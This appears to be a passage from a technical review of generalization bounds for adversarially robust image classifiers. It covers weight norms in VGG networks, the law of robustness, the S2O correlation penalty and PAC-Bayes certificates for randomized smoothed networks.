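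Even a huge bound could be useful for comparing models if networks with larger bounds also had larger generalization gaps. Explicit factors for network size make such comparisons less reliable. In experiments with 1,000 MNIST training images, Chu found that making a network deeper or wider did not greatly increase its generalization gap, although many bounds grow quickly with both depth and width. Weight norms are a more promising basis for ranking networks.

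### Weight norms and the gap in VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues tested the role of weight norms in their 2026 paper on adversarial Rademacher complexity. They trained 88 VGG models, with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack was projected gradient descent with ℓ_∞ radius 8/255, using 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. For each model they computed the product of the layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin. They used the 5th percentile of the margins over the training set, measured on attacked images for adversarially trained models.

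This ratio was consistently larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, where all three training errors were close to zero, the gaps between test and training error were:

| Training | Test images | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unaltered | 10.45 |
| Adversarial | unaltered | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | attacked | 58.90 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the first increase to the larger norms. This fits the theory, since the same ordinary bound applies to both networks and only the norms and margins in it differ. But adversarial training also changes many other things about a network, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

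The paper attributes the second increase to the factors that don't depend on training, including ε, but this explanation is weak. The attack raises the input factor by only about 6% for typical CIFAR-10 images, while the gap more than doubled. The formula for attacked images also has an extra factor for the network's width, but that factor comes from the proof, as noted earlier, and not from the attack.

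The ordinary network under attack is also a problem for the argument. Judging by the bounds, it should have a gap larger than 10.45 points, but its gap was zero, as noted in the introduction. Xiao and colleagues set this case aside as degenerate. A zero gap is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit, but it shows that the gap need not be proportional to the bound.

Their tests of weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, come closer to a causal test because they change the norms deliberately. Adversarial training with weight decay gave smaller norms and a smaller robust gap than training without it. In tests of more finely spaced penalties on VGG-16, the gap was smallest at intermediate values, roughly 0.003 to 0.007, but training error rose with the penalty. At penalties of 0.006 and above, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, and at 0.009 both training and test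 error reached 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

Some of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from a worse fit to the training data, so this test has the same weakness as the ℓ_1 experiments on MNIST.

The smallest ratio of norms to margin in that series was 6.01 × 10¹², at a penalty of 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² after ordinary training. A bound proportional to either number is useless as a guarantee. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds for their CIFAR-10 networks exceed 10⁹, and say that finding tighter norm-based bounds is an open problem for ordinary risk too.

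### Smoothness, overfitting and the law of robustness

Xiao and colleagues suspect that adversarial training produces large norms because networks with small norms can't fit the attacked training images. In a related result called the law of robustness, Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting them, if the data distribution has a concentration property called isoperimetry. With n examples in d dimensions, keeping the function's slope below a fixed constant takes on the order of nd parameters, or about 47 million for MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection with robust generalization as an open problem.

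More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, study this connection for squared loss and ℓ_2 attacks. Let v be the variance of the label noise, t the ordinary training loss, and Λ the largest slope of the function (its Lipschitz constant). An attack of radius ε can move a prediction by at most Λε, so the adversarial training loss is at most (√t + Λε)². No function can have an expected loss below v. Therefore

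robust generalization gap ≥ v − (√t + Λε)².

For v = 0.25, t = 0.01, Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, so a smooth function that fits noise must have a large gap. But the lower bound is higher, 0.24, when ε = 0, so it doesn't explain why gaps are larger under attack. For Λ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound is negative and gives no information.

The next step combines this lower limit with the generalization theorem, which implies that a class has a large Rademacher complexity if any of its functions has a large gap. The complexity of functions with slope at most Λ grows with Λ, so Λ must be large for overfitting to occur. For the whole class, More and colleagues find that Λ must be at least of order n^{1/d}, the same rate Wu and colleagues proved without an attack. For only the functions with a small adversarial loss, the limit on Λ also depends on ε and weakens as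 ε grows.

Neither version restricts networks for images in practice. With n = 60,000 and d = 784, n^{1/d} is 1.014. The second version applies only when the training loss is below the noise level by more than 2Cn^{−1/d}, where C depends on d. Labels between −1 and 1 have a noise variance of at most 1, so this condition can be met only if C is about 0.5 or less, but the covering step in the proof alone contributes a factor of about 17.

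These results also don't depend on the number of parameters, because they treat all functions with a given Lipschitz constant together. More and colleagues leave for future work both experiments and an extension to the losses used in classification. The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for a classifier's predicted labels, because they jump at the decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) therefore replaces it with another measure, class stability.

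### Turning a bound into a training penalty

A vacuous bound can still suggest what to penalize during training, as the experiments with spectral normalization showed. *S2O* (Second-Order Statistics Optimization; Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses the PAC-Bayes bound for the exact worst-case loss in this way. The earlier proofs add independent noise to every weight, but S2O allows the random weights to be correlated, so its bound for ℓ_2 attacks depends on their correlation matrix.

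The method penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of this matrix. For two uncorrelated weights, the matrix has two ones on the diagonal and the penalty is 2. With a correlation of 0.5, the penalty rises to 2 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.5. Estimating correlations among millions of weights directly would take too much computation, so Jin and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which treats the distribution of the weights as Gaussian near the trained solution. They can then control the correlations through the normalized covariance of each layer's outputs, which they can compute from the data during training.

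Jin and colleagues report that the penalty improves robustness and generalization, both alone and when added to other adversarial training methods. Their tests include vision transformers and several image datasets, such as Tiny-ImageNet.

As with spectral normalization, these gains are stronger evidence for the method than for the theorem. The bound behind the method still contains the product of spectral norms, which the correlation penalty doesn't target. A bound of several hundred can fall by half and remain vacuous while the network improves for some other reason. A direct test would check whether reductions in the bound predict reductions in the gap across many networks.

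### Bounds below 1 for random, smoothed networks

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) gives adversarial risk bounds that are below 1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 under ℓ_2 attacks, but for a different kind of classifier. This classifier draws its weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. It also uses randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common prediction. Smoothing makes it possible to certify an input without finding the worst attack.

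If a classifier outputs its most common class with probability p when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input, then no ℓ_2 attack of radius below σΦ^{−1}(p) can change which class is most common, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, this certified radius is 1.03 when p = 0.98 and 0.64 when p = 0.9. The robust training loss counts an example as an error if the prediction is wrong or the certified radius is no larger than the attack radius, so it is never below the adversarial 0-1 loss.

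The PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds the adversarial risk, averaged over the random weights. It gives the largest error rate q for which the KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the training loss as its probability and the other with q, is at most

( KL + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The KL in this formula again measures how far the distribution of the random weights is from a distribution fixed in advance, called the prior. If both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation ξ in every weight, the KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2ξ², which involves no product of layer norms.

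The choice of prior greatly affects the bound. In the three-layer example, the squared weights add up to 54. If ξ = 0.03, δ = 0.01, and the robust training loss of the random, smoothed network is 0.10, a prior centred at zero gives a KL of 30,000 and a bound of 0.57. If the prior is instead trained on half of the images, and training on the other half moves the weights by a distance of 1, KL falls to 556 and the bound to 0.17, even though only 30,000 images count toward n. These numbers are useful only if the network still works after the noise is added to its weights.

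Mustafa and colleagues trained their priors on 50% of the MNIST data and 70% of the CIFAR-10 data. Without a trained prior, their CIFAR-10 network did no better than random guessing. With one, the bounds were only slightly above the share of errors and uncertified predictions on test images. This gap was similar for the 4.8-million-parameter MNIST network and the 41-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network, and adversarial training improved the certificates without widening the gap much. Removing the KL penalty from training made the CIFAR-10 bounds vacuous.

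Smoothing the inputs matters because random weights can make a classifier more vulnerable. For example, if a linear classifier has 784 weights and Euclidean norm 1, adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each weight raises the norm to about 3, so an ℓ_2 attack can lower the margin about three times as much. Mustafa and colleagues prove this effect more generally for linear classifiers. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, unsmoothed deterministic networks had higher error rates under projected gradient descent than the certified upper bounds for smoothed networks.

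The guarantee covers only ℓ_2 attacks, and it doesn't cover the single network that ordinary adversarial training returns. Mustafa and colleagues trained against ℓ_2 radii up to 1.0, while an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ_2 norm of 1.7. Certifying each image takes about 3 million network evaluations, from 300 draws of the weights and about 10,000 noisy copies of the image per draw. Training and certification on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

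The theorem also needs a correction because only 300 draws of the weights were tried. The paper prints this correction in two forms, one divided by 300 and one by the number of images, and only the first is valid. In the example above, the valid form raises the robust training loss from 0.10 to 0.17 and the final bound from 0.17 to 0.25, which is still informative.

*Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models* (Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues, 2026) also reports non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. It divides the input space into regions and uses a network's local robustness to bound its error. Earlier bounds of this type applied a single global robustness term. The new bound scales that term by the numbers of stable and unstable samples in each region, and it came close to the measured performance of a range of robust networks. But it bounds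 the error on new, unaltered images, so it gives no guarantee for images that an attacker has altered.
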